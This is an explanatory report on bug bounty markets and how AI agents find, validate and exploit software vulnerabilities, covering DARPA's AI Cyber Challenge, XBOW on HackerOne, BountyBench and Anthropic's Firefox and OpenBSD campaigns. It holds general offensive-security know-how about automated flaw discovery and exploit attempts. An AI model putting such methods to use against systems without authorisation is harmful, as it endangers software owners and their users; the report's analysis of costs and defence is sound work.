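# Bug bounty markets under automated vulnerability discovery by AI agents

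## How a bug bounty market works

A bug bounty programme is a standing offer by a software owner to pay outsiders for each valid report of a security flaw. Companies, governments and some open-source projects make such offers. Some run their own programmes, while others hire a platform, a company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that runs programmes for many owners. People and firms that look for flaws and report them are usually called researchers.

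AI agents now do part of this work. An AI agent is a language model that runs tools by itself over many steps. It can send a request to a website, read the reply, use it to choose the next request, and write up the result. Bounty platforms also call these agents hackbots.

### What owners pay for

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do harm. Many are small. For example, an online shop might show each invoice at a web address ending in the invoice number without checking who is asking, so anyone who changes the number can read a stranger's invoice. Others are far more serious, such as one found in Log4j, an open-source component that other programs use to log their activity. Anyone may read, change and reuse open-source code, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all built Log4j into their products. Ellis and Bollampalli write in *Bug Bounties and FOSS* that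 a routine update in 2013 introduced a flaw that let attackers run any code on a victim's machine. Nobody noticed it for about eight years. On 21 November 2021 a researcher emailed the few volunteers who maintained Log4j, and attackers were using the flaw before the volunteers had finished the fix.

An owner could search for such flaws with its own staff, or hire a firm for a penetration test, a contracted attempt to break in. Ellis and Bollampalli point out that a penetration test costs the same whether it finds two flaws or a dozen, and that staff draw salaries whatever they find. A bounty programme pays only when somebody delivers a flaw that qualifies, so researchers are not paid for hours in which they find nothing. Bugcrowd adds that fifty searchers find more than five. It also asks owners who balk at paying $20,000 for a critical flaw to consider what they would pay to prevent a breach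 that made the news. That last argument deserves some skepticism because Bugcrowd earns its living from these programmes, but the saving on unsuccessful searches does not depend on it.

Companies can also pay researchers to keep quiet about flaws. Netscape, an early web browser maker, started the first widely recognised programme after a run of bad press, hoping researchers would stop publicly announcing flaws in its software.

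A vulnerability disclosure programme is a cheaper arrangement in which the owner publishes a way to report flaws but promises no money. Bugcrowd's *The 2021 Ultimate Guide to Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) describes "kudos points" as the standard thanks, with an occasional payment for a finding of significant impact. Someone who happens to find a flaw may report it for thanks, but few people will spend a week looking for one unless they know beforehand what they would be paid.

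### One report, from submission to fix

Suppose a researcher finds the invoice flaw at a shop whose programme runs on Bugcrowd. The researcher starts with the programme brief, a page where the shop lists the systems open to testing and the reward for each grade of severity. They search at their own expense, then spend more time writing a report that must let a stranger repeat the attack. A good report includes a proof of concept, a working demonstration that the flaw exists.

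Each submitted report goes through triage, which means checking whether it is real, new, in scope and serious, and sending it to whoever can fix it. At Bugcrowd, a staff engineer does this. The company aims to act on a new report within three business days, or within one for a critical flaw, though acting may only mean sending a question back. The shop pays for triage through the platform's service fee or commission.

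The engineer also looks for duplicates, which are correct reports of a flaw that someone else reported first. A duplicate normally earns nothing. Owners can upload a list of flaws they already know about, and reports that match it also count as duplicates. An owner that uploads no list should expect to pay for every valid flaw in scope, including those it already knew about.

The next step is the severity rating. Bugcrowd's public scale has five grades, from P1 (critical, highest reward) to P5 (informational, no reward). Other programmes use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public method for calculating a score from properties of a flaw, such as how complex the attack is and whether it needs a login. At GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, engineers calculate the CVSS score and derive the reward from it, according to the company's published procedure, *HackerOne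 Process*.

Bugcrowd asks the shop to accept a triaged report within seven days. When the shop accepts it, the shop sets a reward within the advertised range and pays it from a pool it has already funded. Its developers write, test and release the fix, usually days to weeks later. The industry calls this work remediation, and the shop alone pays for it.

GitLab, which uses HackerOne for first-line triage, can pay researchers part of the reward at triage and the rest once the fix ships. If 30 days pass, it may pay an approved award without waiting for the fix. One colleague must approve an award for a low or medium severity flaw, and two must approve an award for a high or critical one. GitLab usually trusts HackerOne's validation, but when its own engineers test a report, they write their own exploit because the researcher's might contain something malicious.

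Most reports never get as far as a fix. HackerOne's *Report States* sets out how a report can end and what each ending does to the researcher's reputation score on the platform:

| Closing state | Meaning | Reputation | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The owner has fixed a real flaw | +7 | Yes |
| Duplicate | The owner already knew | +2 if the original ends as resolved, 0 if informative, −5 if not applicable | No |
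| Informative | Correct information that needs no action | 0 | No |
| Not applicable | No valid flaw that anyone can reproduce | −5 | No |
| Spam | No legitimate flaw, or an abusive or incomprehensible report | −10 | No |

Owners can make exceptions to the rule on duplicates. GitLab pays a later reporter the difference when the new report shows a more serious impact than the first. It also pays a thank-you when a new report leads staff to realise they wrongly dismissed an earlier one.

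### Participants and money

Some software owners, including Google and Meta, run their programmes in-house and do everything from writing the rules to paying researchers. Most others pay to use a platform such as Bugcrowd, founded in 2011, or HackerOne, founded in 2012. New programmes on Bugcrowd start small and by invitation, and many later open to everyone.

HackerOne has over two million registered accounts, but how many are active is unclear. The best evidence on who finds the bugs comes from *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), which uses Google's internal records. It covers 957 distinct vulnerabilities that 487 researchers reported to Google's main and cloud programmes in 2023 and 2024, about two each. The paper describes two kinds of researcher. Professionals treat bug hunting as a major source of income and respond to higher rewards. Incidental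 researchers, the majority, come across a flaw while using Google's products for other reasons. Most newcomers never find a real bug.

When platforms began to count reports from hackbots, or fully autonomous agents, HackerOne (2025) recorded more than 560 valid ones, under 1 percent of that year's valid reports. In the same release, 70 percent of surveyed researchers said they used AI tools in their work, so the hackbot count is a poor measure of how much AI contributed.

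Open-source projects often have no owner who can pay for bug reports, and many of their maintainers are volunteers, so an outside funder can pay instead. The Internet Bug Bounty has done this since 2013 with money from companies that run programmes on HackerOne. HackerOne's *Supply Chain Bounty Table*, which uses the fund's newer name, suggests that each company set aside 10 percent of its normal bounty budget. The pooled money funds one list of rewards for flaws in the open-source software that the companies share. Researchers must first report a flaw to the maintainers, who fix it and publish a notice. The first reporter can then claim a reward from the fund, which gives 80 percent to the researcher and 20 percent to the project. The fund has paid out over $1 million, but HackerOne (2026) paused new submissions on 27 March 2026.

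Nobody publishes a total for the whole market, but HackerOne reports what owners pay through its own platform. Its 2025 report put that at $81 million, up 13 percent on the year before. SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase* gives the period as July 2024 to June 2025 and attributes $51 million of the total to the 100 largest programmes. The average active programme paid almost $42,000. For the following twelve months, HackerOne (2026) reported $89.1 million, a rise of 10 percent.

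Valid reports grew at nearly the same pace, from 84,900 to 92,194. The earlier count comes from HackerOne's *9th Edition Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* (2025), which also lists an average bounty of $1,090. Dividing $81 million by 84,900 gives only $954, presumably because some valid reports earned nothing.

Google also paid over $17 million in 2025, a record for its vulnerability reward programmes, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. *Google*, a heise online news report, gives more exact figures of $17.1 million to 747 researchers, up from $11.8 million to 660 in 2024. The 2025 mean was about $22,900 per paid researcher, though a few large awards can raise a mean considerably. All these sums cover only rewards, not platform fees, the wages of the people who check reports or the cost of the fixes.

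### What a researcher can expect to earn

Before starting, a researcher is placing a bet. The expected payoff of one report is

expected payoff = v × f × R − C

where v is the chance that the report is valid, f is the chance that a valid report is also the first, R is the reward and C is the cost of searching and writing, in money or in hours at whatever rate the researcher could earn elsewhere.

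In a hypothetical market, the reward is $1,000, half of a researcher's reports are valid, 60 percent of the valid ones arrive first, and each report takes $200 worth of effort. The expected payoff per report is 0.5 × 0.6 × $1,000 − $200, or $100. If more people search the same software and only 40 percent of the researcher's valid reports arrive first, the expected payoff drops to zero, even though the researcher's skill and the reward have not changed.

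A valid rate of one half is high, since Wang and colleagues note that most reports to Google lead to no product bug. The formula treats R as fixed, but the researcher learns it only after the owner has rated the flaw, and Google's reviewers can add a bonus for a good report or deduct for a poor one. The formula also omits reputation, which has some value because platforms offer successful researchers private programmes and live events that others cannot enter.

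### Who pays for a bad report

The formula leaves out the cost of checking reports because the sender doesn't pay it. Suppose each report takes one hour to check, at $100 an hour. On average, ten reports from the researcher with the 60 percent chance of being first contain five mistakes, two duplicates and three new flaws. The owner spends $1,000 on checking and $3,000 on rewards, or about $1,330 for each new flaw.

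A sender might have a language model write reports at $2 apiece and submit them unread. If two in a hundred describe a real flaw, and one of those two is the first to report its flaw, a hundred reports cost the sender $200 and earn $1,000. The owner pays $10,000 to check the reports and $1,000 for the reward, all for a single flaw. The sender makes $800 and has no financial reason to stop.

Owners pay rewards only for findings they have validated, which is why Bugcrowd tells them "There are no false positives in bug bounties". Someone still spends an hour checking each false positive, and the owner pays for that time through fees or wages. HackerOne (2025), describing its own triage service, says that analysts have traditionally spent extensive time closing invalid and duplicate reports and explaining the decisions. Critical findings can take far longer than an hour to check. In HackerOne's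 2026 survey, 111 security leaders at large organisations reported an average of 30 hours to validate one.

The rule that only the first valid report earns money makes this worse. A researcher who spends another day making sure that a flaw is real raises v but lowers f, because somebody else may file first. Reputation gives researchers a reason to check. Under HackerOne's points system, leaving duplicates aside, a researcher whose reports all end as either resolved or not applicable loses points overall if fewer than about 42 percent are valid. But a researcher can ignore questions about a report without losing points, because the report closes as informative after waiting more than 30 days for an answer.

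In 2025, Google's open-source bug bounty programme received 192 reports and rewarded 62, according to heise online, so about two in three had to be checked but earned nothing. By October 2026 Google had frozen the programme, and Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, linked the programme's problems to a large number of poorly researched AI-written reports.

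Google has paid staff to read bug reports, but some projects rely on volunteers. One volunteer, who handles security for the web frameworks Rack and Ruby on Rails, told Ellis and Bollampalli that every report needs a thorough investigation, mostly in secret in case the flaw is real, and that a lot of them are junk. Django, another web framework, pays contractors to sort its reports. The Internet Bug Bounty gives a project its 20 percent only when a report is correct, so maintainers get nothing for the time they spend disproving false ones.

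## What AI agents can find

An AI agent looking for flaws follows much the same steps as the researcher who found the invoice flaw. It can work on many targets at once and at any hour, so its main limits are the cost of running the model and the kinds of flaw it can confirm.

### How an agent searches

An agent starts with a program's source code, or with a running program or website that it can probe. It forms a hypothesis, such as that a web page doesn't check who is requesting it. It then runs a tool to test the hypothesis and uses the output to refine or drop it. When a test succeeds, the agent repeats it from a clean start, writes a proof of concept and drafts a report. Some systems also write a patch and rerun the proof of concept to see whether it fails.

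This loop works on very different kinds of software. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that found flaws in Windows drivers, the Linux kernel, the kernel of Apple's operating systems, device firmware and web applications. Older methods needed a human expert to supply knowledge of the target and to step in along the way.

Confirming findings is the most important step for the bounty market, because language models often misjudge their own results. *Discovery or Memorization* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,353 failed attempts by AI agents to find flaws in running applications. In about 14 percent, the main problem was that the agent misread its own results. One agent took a web server's success code as proof of a break-in, although the page it received reported that access was unauthorised.

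Builders therefore add a check that does not depend on the model's output alone. If the suspected flaw corrupts memory, a program can run the software on the input and check whether it crashes. If the flaw is cross-site scripting (XSS), which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, an automated browser can open the page and check whether the code runs. XBOW, a start-up that sells an automated penetration tester, calls these checks validators. Some of its validators also use a language model, according to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a professor who works on XBOW's system, favours checks without one. He told an audience that he had given them "lots of good reasons not to trust language models", according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

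In the payoff formula, a validator raises v, the chance that a report is valid, but uses computing time. Validators also influence which flaws agents find, since checks for crashes are much easier to write than checks for broken business rules.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest contest for such systems was the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025. DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised it with ARPA-H, a government agency that funds health research. The goal was to build systems that find and fix flaws, without human help, in the open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. DARPA considers doing this by hand slow and expensive, and thinks too few people can do it.

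DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge used simplified programs in a controlled test environment, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the paper by AIxCC's winning team. For AIxCC, the organisers planted flaws in real projects, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a study by contestants and organisers, that most of these flaws were new but modelled on old ones, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data.

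The semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven, and DARPA awarded each finalist $2 million (DARPA, 2024). The final, a year later, lasted about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The rules banned human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second. The 48 scored tasks covered 24 projects and 63 planted flaws. In 16 tasks a system had to search a whole project, and in the other 32 it examined a recent change to the code.

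The organisers based the points on how much developer time a correct submission would save, or a wrong one waste:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| A proof: an input that makes the program fail | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether another tool's warning is real | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking the proof, patch or warning for one flaw | −7 to 7 |

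Late submissions earned as little as half the points of immediate ones. An accuracy rule also reduced a team's score on each task, slightly at first and then more steeply as accuracy fell. A team that was right half the time lost about 6 percent, and one that was right 40 percent of the time lost 13 percent. Theori, a company whose system submitted many wrong patches, finished third but would have finished second without this rule.

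DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 37 percent of the planted flaws in the semifinal. In the final they found 54 of 63, or 86 percent, and patched 43. DARPA says the teams patched 68 percent of the flaws they identified, up from 25 percent in the semifinal, but 43 is 68 percent of all 63 planted flaws and 80 percent of the 54 found. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, so some accounts still give lower shares.

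Team Atlanta, a group from three universities and Samsung Research, won the $4 million first prize with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits. Much of the gap came from systems breaking down. Wireshark's test files alone needed about a terabyte of disk space, and two leading systems stopped scoring around the time the Wireshark task arrived or soon after. Team Atlanta also stressed that the long contest demanded great reliability.

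All seven systems combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail. To see what the models added, Zhang, Park and colleagues later ran fuzzing alone on the same 63 flaws. It found 34, made up of 30 of the 40 in C projects and only 4 of the 23 in Java projects. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing alone missed. The models helped most when a recent code change pointed towards the flaw, or when the input had to follow a complicated format such as a spreadsheet file.

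The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, because the projects were real. DARPA initially counted 18, six in C and 12 in Java. The maintainers of one C project had found and patched theirs in parallel. The teams supplied 11 patches, all for Java flaws. The later study by Zhang, Park and colleagues raised the count to 25 unplanted flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Every team found at least one.

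### The cost figure and the release of the systems

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task and compares it with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The two are hard to compare because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts each successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle as a task, so one flaw can produce several tasks. The presentation also puts total spending at $359,000, enough for about 2,360 successful tasks at $152 each. Zhang, Park and colleagues list only 590 submissions from all seven teams, including wrong ones but not duplicates. DARPA must therefore have calculated the $152 from a different count of successes or from only part of the spending.

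Team Atlanta spent about $103,300 in the contest and received credit for 43 proofs of flaws, or about $2,400 per proof. That money also paid for 31 correct patches. The figure excludes the cost of the years the team spent building its system.

DARPA required all seven finalists to release their systems as open source. Four teams did so on the day of the results, and the organisers added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that put the technology into real infrastructure software. Zhang, Park and colleagues warn that the systems were built for large cloud clusters, while a volunteer maintainer needs something cheap that runs on one machine.

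### What planted flaws cannot show

Each scored project in the contest came with harnesses, small programs that feed inputs to the code under test. The organisers left five projects out of the scoring because they had no harnesses. A researcher in a live programme has to find or build what the contest supplied. Somebody testing an online shop from outside, for example, has no harness and often no source code.

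The contest also had no equivalent of the bounty rule that only the first report of a flaw earns money. The organisers accepted roughly 200 proofs, an estimate based on the teams' accuracy figures. These covered at most 79 different flaws, 54 planted and 25 real. In a bounty programme, more than half of the proofs would have been duplicates.

An input that crashed the program was enough to score, so no system had to persuade a software owner that a flaw was in scope and worth fixing. Patches are harder to judge. When Zhang, Park and colleagues had two general-purpose patching agents repair the planted flaws, experts rejected 38 to 46 percent of the patches that had passed every automatic check.

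### Hackbots on HackerOne

HackerOne's figures come from programmes whose owners judged the reports. In *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, a post on HackerOne's site, Williams counts more than 1,100 hackbot submissions in the reporting period, nearly half of them valid. Google's open-source programme rewarded a smaller share in 2025, about a third, although its software and rules differ. The range of flaws was narrow, with cross-site scripting (XSS) making up 78 percent of the valid hackbot findings, or about 440 reports.

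One company may have sent most of the hackbot submissions. By June 2025, XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports through HackerOne and reached first place on its US leaderboard, which ranks researchers by reputation points. If HackerOne counted these reports as hackbot submissions, its figures mostly reflect one well-funded system and are weak evidence about the average hackbot.

XBOW began by collecting programme rules with language models and some manual work. This sometimes failed, and one programme that did not allow automatic scanners removed XBOW. The company then scored websites on features such as login forms and their underlying technology, and grouped near-identical copies so that the agent would not search the same site twice. The agent looked for flaws and the validators tested its findings. XBOW describes the findings as fully automated, but its security team reviewed each one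 before submission because HackerOne's policy on automated tools required it.

XBOW published these outcomes:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged but not resolved | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

XBOW also wrote that programme owners confirmed every submission, but its own table of results shows otherwise. Owners accepted 433 of the 886 reports that had been decided, or 49 percent, and another 23 percent were duplicates. A further 158 reports were undecided. Most of the 303 triaged reports went to unpaid vulnerability disclosure programmes, so a high rank on the leaderboard can come with little income. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that the tool had earned less from bug hunting than it cost to run (*Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting*).

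Other people CyberScoop interviewed questioned the ranking. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins said that such tools excel in volume but not yet in business impact, and that XBOW mostly found flaws of low to medium severity. Several people objected to ranking a company with staff and investors against individuals, and HackerOne has since separated the two on its leaderboards. Amélie Koran, a security practitioner, described XBOW's findings as "surface material".

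De Moor disagreed, and some evidence supports the company. XBOW found a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks remote-access product that affected more than 2,000 machines. The company also reports that owners rated 296 of its 885 submissions over 90 days as high or critical. But owners had accepted or left open fewer than 885 reports in total, so those ratings must include some reports that owners closed without accepting.

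XBOW topped HackerOne's global leaderboard for the second quarter of 2025. Waisman (2025), XBOW's head of security, then announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the company would stop competing for rank and concentrate on testing customers' software before release. Waisman wrote that the tool would free people to work on new kinds of vulnerability and on flaws specific to one application.

### Measuring agents' work in dollars

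Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, valued agents' work using bounties that owners had already paid. They rebuilt 25 open-source systems containing 40 flaws, with original rewards from $10 to $30,485. Each agent had three kinds of task:

- **Detect** gave the agent the software and asked it to find a flaw and write a working proof.
- **Exploit** described one flaw and asked for a proof.
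- **Patch** described one flaw and asked for a fix.

In Detect, a proof usually counted if it worked on the current version and failed on a version with one of the known flaws repaired. This method identifies which flaw the agent found, and it also works for flaws that don't cause a crash. In one system, for example, a user could delete another organisation's project because the code never checked whether the user had permission. The server keeps running normally, so a test for crashes would miss the flaw.

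Eight agents had up to three attempts at each task. The best at Detect, OpenAI's Codex coding agent with the o3 model, found 5 of the 40 flaws, worth $3,720 in bounties, and used $123 in model fees. Agents did far better when given a description of the flaw, with top scores of 67.5 percent on Exploit and 90 percent on Patch. The most valuable flaw had a bounty of $30,485, far more than any agent's Detect total, so no agent found it.

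The eight agents together completed $9,700 of Detect work, but this total counts a flaw once for each agent that found it. About $7,900 of it came from flaws that became public after the models' training data ended, so memory is unlikely to explain most of the success. The profit is harder to interpret because the researchers had already installed and configured every system, which took up to tens of hours each, and no rival was trying to report the same flaws first.

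A similar benchmark contains 120 flaws from professional audits of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), the benchmark's developers also concluded that finding flaws was the main obstacle and that fixing them was easier.

Newer models have done much better than these 2025 models. In *PatchBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3 percent of SEC-bench, an older set of 300 repair tasks in C and C++ software, with a limit of $5 per task. The model may have memorized some of the fixes, because the flaws and their fixes were public. Each repair was also tested against only one proof of concept.

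Success in a live programme is stronger evidence of what agents can find than a benchmark score. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) contains 344 tasks from the Linux kernel and the parts of the Chrome and Firefox browsers that run JavaScript. While testing agents on it, the researchers came across three vulnerabilities and earned a $20,000 bounty from Google, more than five times what the best BountyBench agent would have earned.

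### Routine flaws and hard flaws

Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that many of the flaws agents found in 2025 were relatively easy to test for and easy for a program to confirm. Such routine flaws follow known patterns, and a check can detect them without taking into account what the application is for. Yang and colleagues distinguish two groups of these flaws. One involves the basic handling of memory and simultaneous tasks, and the other involves common components such as databases and file systems.

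Their third group is business-logic flaws, which break a rule specific to one application. The invoice flaw is one of these, because nothing would be wrong if the numbered addresses led to press releases. The requests and replies may look the same in both cases, so the agent has to work out who should be allowed to see what.

Routine vulnerabilities can still be important and hard to find. A memory flaw in a browser can be deeply buried and very valuable, even though a crash is enough to expose it. This is one reason why strong results on browsers, such as the 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla credited to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in one Firefox release, are not enough to establish how well agents handle business rules.

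In 2025, people close to the market expected those rules to stay difficult for AI. Prins told CyberScoop that a loophole in a workflow is very hard for an AI to find because it must understand the application's intent and business context. Williams reported that access control flaws were becoming more common on HackerOne while XSS was declining, and that findings that required understanding the system tended to earn more.

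By September 2026 agents were finding some of these flaws. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a successor to BountyBench, tested five coding agents on 13 Android apps using 495 probes, which are automatic checks that a particular security rule still holds. Home Assistant, for instance, can unlock a front door when its owner's phone arrives home, so no other app should be able to change the phone's recorded location. One agent found a way for another app to change it, a flaw nobody had reported before.

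The best agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, broke at least one rule in 53.8 percent of the apps when it could install a malicious app on the victim's phone. It could study only a scrambled copy of each app, not the source code. With just an ordinary account on the app's server, it broke a rule in 2 of 12 apps, and the other four agents broke rules in the same two. Across all the tests, 124 runs broke a rule, and in every case the rule was specific to the app. The generic probes, such as those for crashes and leaked secrets, detected nothing.

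Building and running the benchmark led to 23 new vulnerability reports, and maintainers had validated 12 of them when the paper came out. Three flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs, which suggests that people using similar agents would often submit duplicate reports to a bounty programme.

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues set a harder test using 132 real business-logic flaws, with names, version numbers and other clues removed that could help a model recognise the software. Each of the six agents had 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. The best, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, found the intended flaw in 23 percent of attempts. Together, the agents found 63 of the 132 flaws.

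When the researchers restored the product names for 20 of the flaws, success rose from 21 to 41 percent. A researcher in a live programme normally knows whose software it is, so the lower figure may understate how well agents would do there. That figure also counts only the intended flaw. In one test GPT-5.4 reported four other real defects and scored nothing, although an owner might have paid for them. But prior knowledge of famous open-source software will help less with a company's private application.

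Extra time and money did not help much. The researchers chose ten unsolved flaws, raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50, and added newer models. Only 8 of 160 planned attempts succeeded, and 5 of those would have fitted within the original limits. OpenAI's safeguards blocked every attempt by GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, so its ability on these flaws is unknown.

The most common cause of failure, at 35 percent, was that the agent never worked out which user should be barred from which action. People who know the application can supply some of that knowledge in advance. Zhang, Huang and colleagues spent about 30 hours on each app, identifying its security rules and writing probes for them. Once a probe exists, a program can use it to check any later proof that breaks the same rule.

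## What a valid finding costs

The cost of a valid finding includes the agent run that found the flaw, the runs that found nothing, and the work of checking what agents report. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) built a cost model that includes all three and applied it to campaigns by Anthropic and by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

### Five costs

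The model begins with candidates, suspected flaws that nobody has confirmed yet, and splits the spending into five parts:

| Cost | What it pays for | What it grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Model fees, and machines to build and run the software | Number of runs |
| Validation | Reproducing candidates and removing repeats | All candidates, real or not |
| Impact | Showing that an attacker could use the flaw | Real flaws |
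| Packaging | Tests, a patch and an explanation of the change | Real flaws |
| Receiver's triage | Prioritising, reviewing and releasing the fix | Real flaws |

The cost of generation is the easiest to calculate. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. A run that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $15, and a thousand such runs $15,000, plus the cost of the machines.

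Validation equals the number of candidates times the hours per check times the checker's hourly wage. The cost per validated finding is then

cost per validated finding = (generation + validation) ÷ (candidates × v)

where v is the share of candidates that are real vulnerabilities.

Model spending per candidate is much lower than the full cost per real flaw, and it can make the worse system look better. Suppose system A spends $1,000 to produce 100 candidates, 5 of them real, while system B spends $4,000 to produce 20 candidates, 10 of them real. Model spending is $10 per candidate for A and $200 for B. If checking each candidate takes an hour at $150, A costs $16,000 in total, or $3,200 per real flaw, and B costs $7,000, or $700 per real flaw.

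Cheaper models do not remove this problem, because the checking cost per real flaw is the cost of one check divided by v. For system A, that is $150 ÷ 0.05 = $3,000, even if the model were free.

Pesoli and colleagues use separate formulas for other results. For a flaw with proven impact, they add the impact cost and divide again by the share of real flaws that attackers could exploit. For an accepted fix, they instead add the costs of packaging and the receiver's triage. None of these costs is a price, since buyers also care about things like scarcity and exclusive access.

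A bounty researcher must also report the flaw first, so they break even when the reward equals the cost per validated finding divided by f, the chance of being first. A flaw that costs $700 to find and check needs a reward of about $1,170 if the researcher is first 60 percent of the time.

### Mythos Preview and the $50 run

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could secure important software before similar models became widely available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff used the model to search open-source projects. They put each project and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain an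 interesting bug. Separate agents then searched different files, starting with the most likely, to avoid all finding the same flaw. A final agent filtered out reports that were correct but unimportant.

One target was OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on it cost under $20,000 in total and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash OpenBSD machines over the internet, along with "several dozen more findings".

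Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48 findings, which gives an average cost per finding of at most $833 for 24 and at most $417 for 48. A higher count would lower the average. But Anthropic did not publish how many findings were duplicates, minor, or not security flaws, and excluding those would raise the average.

The $20,000 also covers only the runs. Anthropic hired security contractors to check reports before sending them to maintainers, but the hours they spent are not public. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of 198 reports. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic found across all projects, so most of the later costs were still to come.

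The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues write that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody knows in advance which run will succeed. At an average of $20 a run, $50 buys two or three runs. If each finding came from a different run, those runs would have roughly a one in ten chance of finding anything and about a one in 400 chance of finding that flaw. Some people call it a "$20,000 bug", which is also wrong, because $20,000 was the cost of the whole campaign, not of one finding.

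A search of FFmpeg, widely used video-processing software, took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. It found several important vulnerabilities, with no false positives. Most of the flaws corrupted memory, so an automatic check could confirm them at little cost. Carlini and colleagues say they have no such near-perfect check for logic flaws. The OpenBSD average is therefore a poor guide to the cost of finding flaws like the one in the shop's invoices.

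### The first Firefox campaign

The Firefox campaign shows how many reports an owner has to read for each vulnerability. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes using Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, to search nearly 6,000 of the browser's source files. The model reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed it, and by the time they had filed the report, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla encouraged them to send everything without checking each item, which moved much of the validation work from Anthropic to Mozilla.

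Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports over two weeks. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those as high severity, so its engineers handled about five reports for each vulnerability and eight for each high-severity one.

Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* describes the remaining 90 reports as real bugs, including logic errors that fuzzing had missed. Mozilla's engineers have fixed most of them. A bounty programme would normally have paid nothing for these reports.

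Anthropic did not publish the cost of the search. Pesoli and colleagues assume $5,000 to $20,000, or $227 to $909 per accepted vulnerability. They also assume each of the 112 reports took half an hour to two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour. That adds $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. The total is about $480 to $3,450 per accepted vulnerability.

At the low end of both ranges, checking costs slightly more than the model, and at the high end it costs nearly three times as much. These ranges only illustrate how much checking could matter, because nobody measured the hours spent on it. They may be too low for serious flaws. At the 30 hours per critical finding from HackerOne's survey, the 14 high-severity flaws alone would have taken 420 hours, worth $42,000 to $105,000. But Anthropic's reports came with small test cases, proofs of concept and suggested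 patches, and Mozilla's engineers began landing fixes within hours of the first reports.

Anthropic reported spending about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to prove the flaws' impact by turning them into exploits. Two attempts succeeded, so the cost was about $2,000 per success. Both exploits worked only in a test version of the browser without some of its defences, including the sandbox that confines a web page's code. Ben Asher and colleagues say that finding flaws cost about a tenth as much as exploiting them. If they are comparing averages, finding each flaw cost roughly $200, near the bottom of the range that Pesoli and colleagues assumed.

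Stronger models have since made this step much easier. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

Human experts can still be necessary, though. Bajaj and colleagues used Opus 4.6 to find a flaw in the networking code of the Linux kernel. The agent worked out the cause of the crash in several hours without help, then spent two days failing to get around one of the kernel's defences. A human expert found a way around it, and the agent did most of the remaining work. The flaw earned $10,000 from kernelCTF, a Google programme that rewards Linux kernel exploits, but the total cost includes the expert's time.

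The published figures and the assumed ones are easy to confuse:

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD campaign, 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 | Published |
| OpenBSD findings | 24 to 48 | Assumed from "several dozen" |
| Firefox reports, vulnerabilities, high severity | 112, 22, 14 | Published |
| Firefox search | $5,000 to $20,000 | Assumed |
| Time to check one Firefox report | 0.5 to 2 hours | Assumed |
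| Checker's cost | $100 to $250 an hour | Assumed |
| Firefox exploit attempts | About $4,000 for two exploits | Published |
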